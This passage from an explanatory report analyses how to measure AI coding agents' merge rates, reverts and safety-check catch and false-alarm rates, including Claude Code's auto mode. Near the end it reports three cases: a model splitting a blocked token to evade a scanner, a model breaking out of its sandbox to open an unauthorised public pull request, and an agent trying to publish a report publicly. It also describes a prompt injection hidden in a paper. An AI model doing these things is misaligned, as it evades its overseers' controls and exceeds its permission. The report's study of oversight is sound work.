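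Yet the mix of tasks explains almost none of the gap between Codex and Copilot. With Codex's mix of tasks and its own merge rate for each kind of task, Copilot would still have had an overall rate of about 43%. The gap is just as wide among bug fixes, where *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* reports merge rates of 81.6% for Codex and 42.4% for Copilot.

A bigger difference may be who decides whether to merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents' attempts to make software run faster. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit pull requests through the account of the person running the agent, who often has the right to merge them. Of the fixes that were merged, that person merged 81% for Codex, 95% for Cursor and 84% for Claude Code. Copilot, Devin and Jules use their own accounts, so somebody else has to accept the change. Self-merging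 can't be the whole explanation, because projects accepted only 42% of Cursor's performance fixes.

When people merged their own agent's work, they did so within an hour in 209 of 306 cases, and 97% of those 209 merges had no written comment from a person. In one case, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a tool for displaying sound, merged a 19-line Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was supposed to store sound data so the program would not have to recalculate it, but the new code never stored anything for decoded audio.

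Merge rates also depend on a project's customs about who may merge without approval. Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 agent pull requests, almost all from Devin, with 953 human ones in the same five repositories (each holding a project's code and history). The projects merged 41% of the agent pull requests and 80% of the human ones. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones, and the merge rates for approved work were nearly equal, at 95% and 96%. Much of the remaining gap arose because people could merge their own unapproved work. Someone other than the author merged 39% of the agent pull requests and 35% of the human ones.

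The same change can have different outcomes. In crewAI, a project for building agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines of code. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed the same deletion, got another contributor's approval, and merged it within 14 minutes.

### What rejections and merges leave out

Agents' pull requests can be rejected for reasons other than agent failure. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 353 rejected pull requests from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars. In 126 (35.7%), they found a clear agent failure, such as a failed test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicated work or inactivity. For the remaining 117 (33.1%), no reason was visible.

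These proportions differed between agents, which changes how their rejection rates compare. In the set that Peralta and colleagues sampled from, projects had rejected 46% of Devin's pull requests and 29% of Codex's. But only 24% of Devin's inspected rejections were clear agent failures, compared with 48% of Codex's. Multiplying these figures suggests that projects rejected about 11% of Devin's pull requests and 14% of Codex's because the agent clearly failed. If every unexplained rejection was also an agent failure, the shares would be about 25% and 24%. These are rough estimates from 153 and 113 inspected cases, but they don't suggest that Devin failed more often than Codex.

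Ehsani and colleagues attributed even fewer rejections to the code. Of the 600 rejected changes they sampled, 133 were rejected for failed checks or for incorrect or incomplete code, 142 duplicated existing work, and 228 were closed without meaningful human involvement. An operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking reviewers to choose a reason whenever they reject a change.

Peralta and colleagues also inspected 364 merged pull requests, and 56 of them (15.4%) had needed visible work from a reviewer. The agent revised the change after feedback in half of these cases, and a reviewer changed the code directly in the other half. Another 288 merges (79.1%) showed no sign of either, and the remaining 20 were unclear. When no review work is visible, the first version may have been good, or nobody may have examined it closely. Copilot and Devin accounted for 54 of the 56 cases with visible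 work, so an operator can't assume that a merge involved the same amount of review for every agent.

Revision before merging is common for human-written pull requests too, so a firm needs its own human baseline before it treats revisions as a sign of a poor agent. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 Claude Code pull requests from early 2025. Projects merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the merged ones went in without further changes. For comparable pull requests that the same people had written without the agent, projects merged 91.0%, and 58.5% of those went in without further changes.

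Time to merge can help identify changes that were merged with little review. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports that agents' merged performance changes took a median of 0.03 hours, or about two minutes, to merge, compared with 2.65 hours for people's. Two minutes leaves little time for review, although someone may have studied the change before submitting it.

Long decision times are also hard to interpret. Qi and colleagues found 37 performance fixes that Devin had closed under its own inactivity rule, after a median of about 210 hours. Those times reflect the rule's time limit rather than a reviewer's deliberation.

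### Whether merged performance fixes work

Performance fixes are a useful test of what a merge shows. A program can pass its tests without running any faster, but researchers can measure its speed later. Qi and colleagues started with the 71,677 pull requests in the larger AIDev version and selected fixes in three steps:

1. A text filter found 7,660 pull requests whose wording suggested a performance fix.
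2. Two language models labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. This left 1,613.
3. Two researchers independently read each remaining case, and another settled disagreements. This left 1,262 fixes by six agents in 582 repositories.

Projects had decided on 1,105 of these fixes and merged 57% of them. Reviewers asked for a measurement of the speed-up in only 3% of rejected cases, and they gave no reason for 61% of rejections.

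Repositories that had merged more of agents' earlier pull requests also accepted more of their performance fixes. Projects that had merged at most 40% of those pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Projects that had never received a pull request from the particular agent accepted 37% of its fixes, while those that had already merged at least 20 of its pull requests accepted 70%. Qi and colleagues found no association between acceptance and the type of inefficiency or the presence of tests.

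This does not prove that reviewers ignored the code. Projects with a good record may give agents more suitable tasks, and when people merge their own agent's work, the record partly reflects their habits. Merged fixes also deleted a larger share of the lines they changed than rejected fixes did, even within individual repositories. A language model then compared 40 pairs of fixes, one merged and one rejected, from the same agent and repository. Without seeing the decisions, it chose the merged fix in 33 pairs. The model may have seen some of these public decisions in training, and reviewers may have improved some of the merged fixes, but the result suggests that the code itself also mattered. An operator can't tell from a rising merge rate alone whether the agent has improved or the reviewers have become used to it.

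Qi and colleagues then ran some of the fixes to see whether they delivered the improvements, using different methods for merged and rejected fixes.

| | Merged fixes | Rejected fixes |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers chose them | Fixes that changed a test and could run without outside systems | Fixes whose description reported a measurement |
| Number that ran | 30 | 23 of the 30 chosen |
| Measurements | 12 runs of each version at each of three workload sizes | 3 runs of each version on one workload |
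| Main standard | At least 5% faster, and reaching any stated figure | At least half of the claimed improvement |
| Met the standard | 18 | 6 |
| Partly met it | 3 | 4 |
| Did not meet it | 9 | 13 |

Of the nine merged fixes that did not meet the standard, six showed no gain of at least 5% and three made the software slower. Most of the tests that came with the merged fixes could not have revealed this. In 17 of the 28 cases where those tests could run on the old code, they also passed, so they didn't detect the problem the fix was supposed to solve.

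Some merged fixes also introduced new faults. Qi and colleagues generated extra tests and found that 14 of the 30 fixes changed the software's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. In 10 of these, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs the software was meant to handle. For example, a faster search in the Java library java-util could miss an entry if a program had added the entries in descending order.

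These samples are too small and selective to give general failure rates. Even if the 30 merged fixes had been a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The researchers chose them partly because they were easy to run, which favoured small fixes whose gains may disappear in a larger program.

The test of rejected fixes was a pilot in which an AI agent took the measurements and, for 16 of the 23 fixes, also invented the workload. The selection, measurements and standards differed between the merged and rejected fixes, so comparing 18 of 30 with 6 of 23 can't show whether reviewers were good at choosing fixes that worked. The results for merged fixes do show that reviewers can accept a performance claim that fails when someone measures it.

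### Noticed faults and actual faults

Operators often use reverts to judge whether merging a change was a mistake. But a revert usually requires someone to notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change instead of fixing it.

At the invented firm, the 920 changes that passed the build included 234 faulty ones. Suppose that reviewers rejected 62 of the faulty changes and 8 correct ones, and that staff later reverted 20 of the merged faulty changes.

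| Invented figures | Correct | Faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the build | 686 | 234 | 920 |
| Turned down by reviewers | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| Merged | 678 | 172 | 850 |
| Later reverted | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The revert rate is 20 out of 850, or 2.4%, but the fault rate is 172 out of 850, or 20%. Staff reverted only about 12% of the faulty changes. If nobody reverts correct changes, the relationship is

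revert rate = fault rate × share of faulty changes that staff revert.

A firm with only 40 faulty merges would have the same 2.4% revert rate if its staff reverted half of them. If the invented firm improved its monitoring and reverted 60 faulty changes instead of 20, its revert rate would rise to 7.1% even though the agent had made no more mistakes.

Faults can stay unnoticed because few customers use a feature, or because the harm appears only months later. Reverts can also overstate faults. Nachuma and Zibran decided not to use reverts as a main outcome because projects also remove sound code when they redesign something.

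Published revert rates are therefore most useful for comparison with human work over the same period. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), projects reverted 10.5% of 267 merged Claude Code pull requests within 90 days. The odds of a revert were 0.90 times those for human pull requests (confidence interval 0.60 to 1.36), so the data did not establish a difference.

Tracking later bug fixes catches some faults that tracking reverts misses, because developers often repair code instead of removing it. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days and found that 22.9% had a later bug fix that edited at least one of the same files. They then used a language model, checked against human judgements, to decide whether each fix corrected the agent's specific change. Only 4.5% of merges had such a fix.

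A dashboard that counts any later fix to the same file would therefore show a rate about five times as high as the verified one. But Takerngsaksiri and colleagues treat the verified rate as a minimum, because their method misses repairs in other files and repairs that take longer than 30 days. It also misses faults that nobody has found.

In the same repositories over the same period, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for human merges (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents' merges therefore probably needed more repairs, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Half of the fixes within the 30 days came in the first week. Within a repository, merges with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix. An operator could recheck the merges with the most commits first, but would also need to recheck some with few commits to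 find out what this rule misses.

Whether a study counts removals or corrections can change its conclusion. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites a finding that agents' code was removed at about the same rate as human code but corrected about 1.5 times as often. It also shows that earlier studies used different units, including files, lines and whole pull requests, which makes their results hard to compare.

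Scanning merged code can find known problems before anyone notices them. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automatic scanner on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found new quality issues. Agents with more issues had mostly submitted larger changes, and the differences between agents largely disappeared after the researchers adjusted for size. Most of the issues concerned maintainability, so a scan can't replace checking whether the change works. To estimate its fault rate, the invented firm needs to do the same kind of random check on the 850 merged changes as after the build.

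### What acceptance measures well

Acceptance is good evidence that the people responsible for a project want a change and think it fits. A build server can't detect whether a feature is unwanted or whether a colleague is already working on the same problem. Nachuma and Zibran examined 60 pull requests, half of them merged. None of the 10 that involved a design disagreement were merged, but 30 of the 32 in which reviewers gave specific feedback and the agent acted on it were.

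Reviewers also know about parts of the project that a change does not touch. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. One reviewer pointed out that the documentation an agent was editing should recommend a different function. The method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher.

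A merge rate is most informative when the same reviewers judge similar tasks in the same repository, and when they did not request the work themselves. Under those conditions, a falling rate is a good reason to look for a change in the agent or its instructions. The rate also helps the firm estimate how much of the agent's output its staff can use, and how much time they spend reviewing work they discard.

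The invented firm could make its 85% merge rate more useful by separating merges where a reviewer tested or commented on the change from those with only a click on record. It should also ask reviewers what they checked.

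## Safety review outcomes: approvals, refusals and missed harms

In a safety review, a person or a program decides whether an action may go ahead, given the harm it could do. This review happens before the action, whereas reviewers who merge a change judge finished work. The invented firm's agent attempted 10,000 actions in the month. Suppose an automatic check reviewed all of them, 100 were harmful, and the check stopped 89 of those along with 40 safe actions.

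### The four results of a review

| Invented figures | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 89 (harm stopped) | 11 (harm missed) | 100 |
| Safe actions | 40 (safe action stopped) | 9,860 (safe action allowed) | 9,900 |
| Total | 129 | 9,871 | 10,000 |

The three rates used for the build apply here too, along with precision.

| Rate | Calculation | Invented firm |
|---|---|---|
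| Catch rate | Harms stopped ÷ all harmful actions | 89 ÷ 100 = 89% |
| Miss rate | Harms missed ÷ all harmful actions | 11 ÷ 100 = 11% |
| False alarm rate | Safe actions stopped ÷ all safe actions | 40 ÷ 9,900 = 0.4% |
| Precision | Harms stopped ÷ all actions stopped | 89 ÷ 129 = 69% |

A check that refuses every action has a catch rate of 100%, and one that allows every action has a false alarm rate of zero, though both are useless. Precision depends on how common harmful actions are. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions had been harmful, the same check would have stopped about 9 of them and 40 safe actions, and its precision would have fallen to 18%.

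The firm's log contains only the bottom row of the first table, 129 refusals and 9,871 approvals. Those two totals are not enough to calculate any of the four rates. If the refusals had been 5 harmful actions and 124 safe ones, the log would look the same, but the catch rate would be 5%. The firm needs another source that establishes which actions were harmful.

A refusal may not reflect a judgement about the action. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails, programs that check an agent's actions before they happen, on the same operations with and without valid permission. Many of the blocked operations came from failed reviews, not correct refusals. Repairing the format of the guardrails' answers produced usable decisions but also changed which permitted requests got through. Adding a second reviewer removed some errors but also led to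 refusals of requests that had valid permission.

A log without refusals can be just as misleading. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic gate reported no failures in 100 test conversations, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects. The gate only checked for crashes and missing replies and applied a few fixed rules. A language model had flagged suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but nobody had connected its notes to the gate.

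### Measuring both kinds of error

An operator can use seeded tests to check whether safety reviews are correct, but the tests need careful design because the same command can be safe in one project and harmful in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears old build files and rebuilds the software. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can recreate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history.

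One test of guardrails used 102 pairs of tasks. In the dangerous version of each pair, a routine command ran a tool that also deleted or overwrote a protected file. The safe version had the same request and command, but the tool was harmless. One existing guardrail, TS-Guard, stopped the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the safe ones, so its refusals did not indicate which tasks were dangerous. Another, Qwen3Guard, stopped no commands in either version, so it had no false alarms.

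The researchers' own approver wrongly stopped 61.8% of the safe twins when it could read only the conversation and the command. When they gave it a report of what the command had done in an isolated trial run, it stopped 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the safe twins. The tasks were designed to hide the harm, so these figures don't estimate how the checks would perform on ordinary work. But an approver that refuses almost everything would have scored very well on a test with only the harmful commands.

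### The seeded test of 1,053 people

The largest published comparison of human and automatic safety review concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, the agent asks its user to approve commands and file changes, while in auto mode a model checks the riskier actions instead. In August, Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). By November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

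Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users reviewed carelessly. The plan rejections show that users don't accept everything the agent offers, but people can reject a plan just because they prefer another design. The two rates therefore describe different kinds of decision.

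The seeded test is better evidence because the right answer was known. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study, and they knew someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

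Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers stopped 6 that auto mode had allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode stopped it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
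| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both auto mode and a tester, 943 would have been stopped, only 6 more than with auto mode alone. If testers had caught 13.6% of every kind of command, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 that auto mode missed. They stopped 6, so the commands auto mode missed were also harder for people to catch. An operator that adds human approval to an automatic check can't assume their mistakes will be unrelated.

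### Approval fatigue

Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, meaning that people who answer many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when each tester would see it, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

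Fatigue of this size would barely show in an approval log. If 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% means 12 fewer refusals, which would raise the approval rate by about a tenth of a percentage point.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without approval prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports had both problems. An approval prompt usually shows a command rather than its effect on files, so a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine even though the script could do anything.

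A long run of approvals is weak evidence that users consider an action safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires with each request and found that asking about more actions could make a system less safe. That result comes from a model rather than from observing reviewers.

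AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* similarly recommends sending people only the riskier decisions and showing them each proposed action's supporting data and likely consequences. It also advises operators to check their review metrics for signs of fatigue. Approval logs can show some of these signs, such as decisions made in a second, but measuring how much the catch rate has fallen requires seeded cases.

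### How far the evidence reaches

Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the result supported a decision to make that product the default. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different dangerous commands the test used, and 1,053 trials of a handful of commands would be much weaker evidence about auto mode than trials of 1,053 different commands. It also doesn't report how often testers or auto mode stopped safe commands in the same sessions.

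The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything they cared about. People may be more careful with their own code. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

Human reviewers did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. The 34 participants who decided on every action stopped 59.6% of the unrequested actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones.

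Several differences could explain why this catch rate was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had frequent reasons to refuse. The whole study took about 11 minutes. Participants also found some actions more objectionable than others, approving an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. Some may have welcomed the call, so the catch rate depends heavily on what the experimenter counts as harm.

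In another group, a model handled some actions itself and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of them. A check that refers doubtful cases to a person therefore needs a catch rate that covers the person's decisions as well as the model's. User surveys can't measure this rate, because Yan's participants reported high control under every design, including the one that stopped the fewest unrequested actions.

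Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode was better than constant human approval, but pointed out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He was more doubtful about a separate test in which no attack through planted instructions succeeded, and asked for more independent confirmation.

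Anthropic's data from real sessions has a different weakness. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

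Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so these percentages don't measure how often serious harm happens in either mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety system flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode (invented figures). At the reported rates, auto mode would have more sessions with serious harm (72 versus 63) despite its lower percentage. Anthropic does not report the totals needed to rule this out. Users also choose their mode, and those who approve each step may be working on riskier tasks. The result agrees with the seeded test but is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned sessions would be.

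### Trading misses for false alarms

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, reports the false alarm rate, which the August article does not. Auto mode allows file reading and edits inside the project without model review. Other actions go to a fast first stage that is biased towards refusal. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision.

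| Test cases | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn refusals, so it removes false alarms but also lets through some harms that the first stage caught. With 100 harmful and 9,900 safe actions, as at the invented firm, the first stage alone would stop about 93 harms and 842 safe actions. Both stages together would stop 83 harms and 40 safe actions. Adding the second stage would therefore avoid about 800 wrong refusals but miss 10 more harms, and whether that is a good trade depends on how bad those 10 harms are.

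The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only cases that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, so it leaves out harms that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to overwriting its saved history. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes systems.

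The fall in the miss rate from 17% in March to 11% in August is not evidence of progress, because the test cases were different. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a test that allows a fairer comparison. It inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode after seeing some of them. Across those attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate for real work.

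Miss rates can be much higher when a request leaves the limits of the user's permission unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on such requests. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a miss rate as high as 81% from this outside testing, and reports that 36.8% of actions fell outside the check's scope. If harmful actions skip a check that often, even a model that flags every harmful action it reviews will miss more than a third of them. Operators need to know whether a published catch rate covers all harmful actions or only those that reached the check.

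Refusals by themselves are also weak evidence that a safety check works well. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions included a refusal, which Anthropic cites as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But false alarms alone could produce that figure, because at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 safe actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong refusal.

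### Why a safer check can report more trouble

Suppose the invented firm had used a weaker review, with the testers' catch rate of 13.6%. The comparison below uses a false alarm rate of 0.4% for both reviews because Anthropic did not publish one for the testers.

| Invented month with 100 harmful actions in 10,000 | Weaker review | Stronger review |
|---|---|---|
| Harms stopped | 14 | 89 |
| Harms missed | 86 | 11 |
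| Safe actions stopped | 40 | 40 |
| Refusals in the log | 54 | 129 |

If the firm replaced the weaker review with the stronger one, its reported harms would rise from 14 to 89 and its refusals would more than double. The agent's behaviour would be the same, and 75 fewer harms would get through. As with the improved build tests, the better check makes the agent look worse, and a manager comparing suppliers by their logs might prefer a supplier whose weaker check reported fewer incidents.

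### Correcting for an imperfect check

If the firm knows its check's error rates, it can estimate how many actions were really harmful, much as it estimated the share of correct changes from the build's pass rate. Let *t* be the true share of harmful actions, *C* the catch rate, *F* the false alarm rate and *f* the share of actions that the check flagged. Flagged actions are either caught harms or false alarms, so

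*f* = *Ct* + *F*(1 − *t*).

Solving for *t* gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives an equivalent formula and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. For the stronger review, which flagged 129 of 10,000 actions, the calculation is

(1.29% − 0.4%) / (89% − 0.4%) = 1.0%,

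or about 100 harmful actions, which is correct. For the weaker review, which flagged 54, it is

(0.54% − 0.4%) / (13.6% − 0.4%) = 1.06%,

or about 106. The extra 6 come from rounding 13.6 stopped harms up to 14 and 39.6 false alarms up to 40. With the weaker review, each additional refusal raises the estimate by about 8 harmful actions, compared with about 1 for the stronger review. The correction therefore works best for checks that need it least.

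Rare harms make the estimate especially sensitive to the false alarm rate, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also found for automatic labels on online content. The stronger review's 129 refusals lead to these estimates:

| Assumed catch rate | Assumed false alarm rate | Estimated harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.4% | 100 |
| 83% | 0.4% | 108 |
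| 89% | 0.2% | 123 |
| 89% | 0.8% | 56 |

Lowering the catch rate by six points changes the estimated number of harmful actions by 8, while doubling the false alarm rate nearly halves it. If the weaker review's false alarm rate were 0.8%, the estimate would be negative, a clear sign that the assumed rates don't fit the log.

The formula requires a catch rate above the false alarm rate, a condition stated in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable as the two rates approach each other. TS-Guard's rates in the paired test were both 8.8%, so the formula's denominator would be zero. The formula also fails for the coffee-ordering agent's gate, which flagged nothing and so missed all 23 confirmed defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction can recover the true rate from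 the gate's output.

Both error rates must also come from cases like the ones in the log. Here, the 89% comes from obviously dangerous commands in August, and the 0.4% comes from the work of Anthropic's employees in an earlier test. These rates are good enough for an invented example, but a real firm should measure both on its own agent's actions and measure them again whenever the check changes.

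### Weighting by severity and reversibility

The rates so far count every harmful action equally, although deleting a customer database is far worse than overwriting a temporary file. Anthropic graded the harm in its flagged sessions from 0 to 10. A 0 was a fully reversible action within the local workspace, a 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 was irreversible harm to the whole company. The 6.3% and 2.4% figures include only harms graded 7 or above, and Anthropic reports that manual sessions did worse at every severity level.

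These grades put harms in order but don't measure their size. A 10 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 5, so an average grade has no clear meaning. An operator can instead report a separate catch rate for each level of severity, or give each kind of harm a weight based on its estimated cost. The weighted miss rate is then

total weight of missed harms / total weight of all harmful actions.

Suppose 90 of the invented firm's 100 harmful actions are reversible and cost $100 each to repair, while 10 are irreversible and cost $50,000 each. Two checks with the same 89% catch rate could then leave very different losses, from $1,100 if all 11 missed actions are reversible to $500,100 if they include all 10 irreversible ones.

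| Invented figures | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible harms missed, out of 90 | 10 | 3 |
| Irreversible harms missed, out of 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Ordinary miss rate | 11% | 11% |
| Cost of missed harms | $51,000 | $400,300 |
| Weighted miss rate | 10% | 79% |

The firm should record separately whether each agent action can be undone, because that determines whether a later check can help. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested YoloFS, which lets an agent see and undo its file changes after each command. In a benchmark that included data leaks, 21.2% of tasks still ended in harm, about the same as the 19.7% with no approval step. The researchers point out that undoing file changes can't recall a credential that has left the system.

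People don't necessarily give irreversible actions extra scrutiny. Of the 34 participants in Yan's study who decided on every action, 12 approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, the same number that approved $12 of unrequested travel insurance. The numbers are small, and an old timesheet may not seem worth protecting. But the firm can't assume that its reviewers' overall catch rate applies to irreversible actions. Since these actions are rare in ordinary work, the firm should include extra examples of them in its seeded tests and calculate the catch rate for them separately.

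## Publication review: checking what leaves the organisation

Publication review means checking anything an agent produces before it reaches people or systems outside the organisation. The invented firm's agent published 200 items in the month, and staff reviewed 180 of them before publication. Mistakes in published items are harder to undo than mistakes inside the firm, because outsiders may read, copy or install an item before anyone corrects it.

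### What counts as publication

An agent can publish without writing anything that looks like an article.

| Form | Who or what receives it | What can remain after the operator removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Code pushed (uploaded) to a public repository | Anyone who looks | Copies, and other people's work based on them |
| Software package in a public registry | Computers that install it, often automatically | Whatever the package did on those computers |
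| Web page | Visitors and search engines | Orders placed at a wrong price |
| Message to a customer | Usually one person | The message and any promise in it |
| Research paper | Other researchers | Later work that relies on it |

Whether an action counts as publication depends on who can see the result. The same command to push code shows it to colleagues if the firm's repository is private and to everyone if the repository is public. The firm's count of 200 comes from its publishing tools, so it leaves out anything the agent sent another way.

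### Five questions for a reviewer

Suppose the agent drafts an email to the customers who paid twice, promising refunds within three days. The reviewer has five questions to answer:

1. Is the content correct? The reviewer compares the email with the payment provider's records and the firm's refund policy.
2. Is anything confidential? The reviewer looks for other customers' details, passwords and internal notes, including in attachments.
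3. Is the destination the intended one? The reviewer checks the actual list of recipients, not the agent's description of it.
4. May the agent publish there? The reviewer looks for a person or rule that allows the agent to email customers.
5. Can readers tell that an agent wrote it? The reviewer checks that the email says so and tells customers how to reach a person.

An item can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, a correct refund notice sent to the wrong customer reveals one person's purchase to another.

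A program can check an address against a list of approved destinations, but judging whether the content is correct usually takes someone who knows the subject. Anthropic reports that a team at Adobe uses agents to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries in over 30 languages, and that engineers then receive the finished changes for review. An engineer who can't read a page's language can still check the price, but not whether the offer's conditions are right.

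Programs can also search for confidential text, such as access tokens (strings that let software log in to a service), but an agent can defeat a simple search. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was trying to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its token, the model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran. The same trick could hide a password in a public upload, although this model wasn't publishing anything.

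If a language model does the review, the item may contain instructions aimed at the model. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper that hid a request for a "balanced but ultimately good review" in tiny text matching the colour of a graph. The publisher retracted the paper. Someone presumably planted that text on purpose, but an agent could accidentally copy similar text from a web page into its own work.

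### Right content, wrong place

OpenAI's report also describes a case where the published content was good but the model was not allowed to publish it. OpenAI had set the model a public challenge called the NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack. The challenge's instructions were to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Its workspace blocked outside access, so it spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions and then opened a public pull request.

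OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, a significant improvement, and six later record submissions cite it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same challenge. A reviewer who checked only the content of the pull request would have had no reason to object. The model that opened it chose the wrong destination and did not have permission to publish there.

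Anthropic's account of auto mode describes a similar attempt. An agent inside the company failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. Anthropic has since added a check on whether the destination of a push or pull request is public, private or trusted, along with rules on where the agent may share secrets and other sensitive information. This one case shows that auto mode can block such an upload, but not what share of them it catches.

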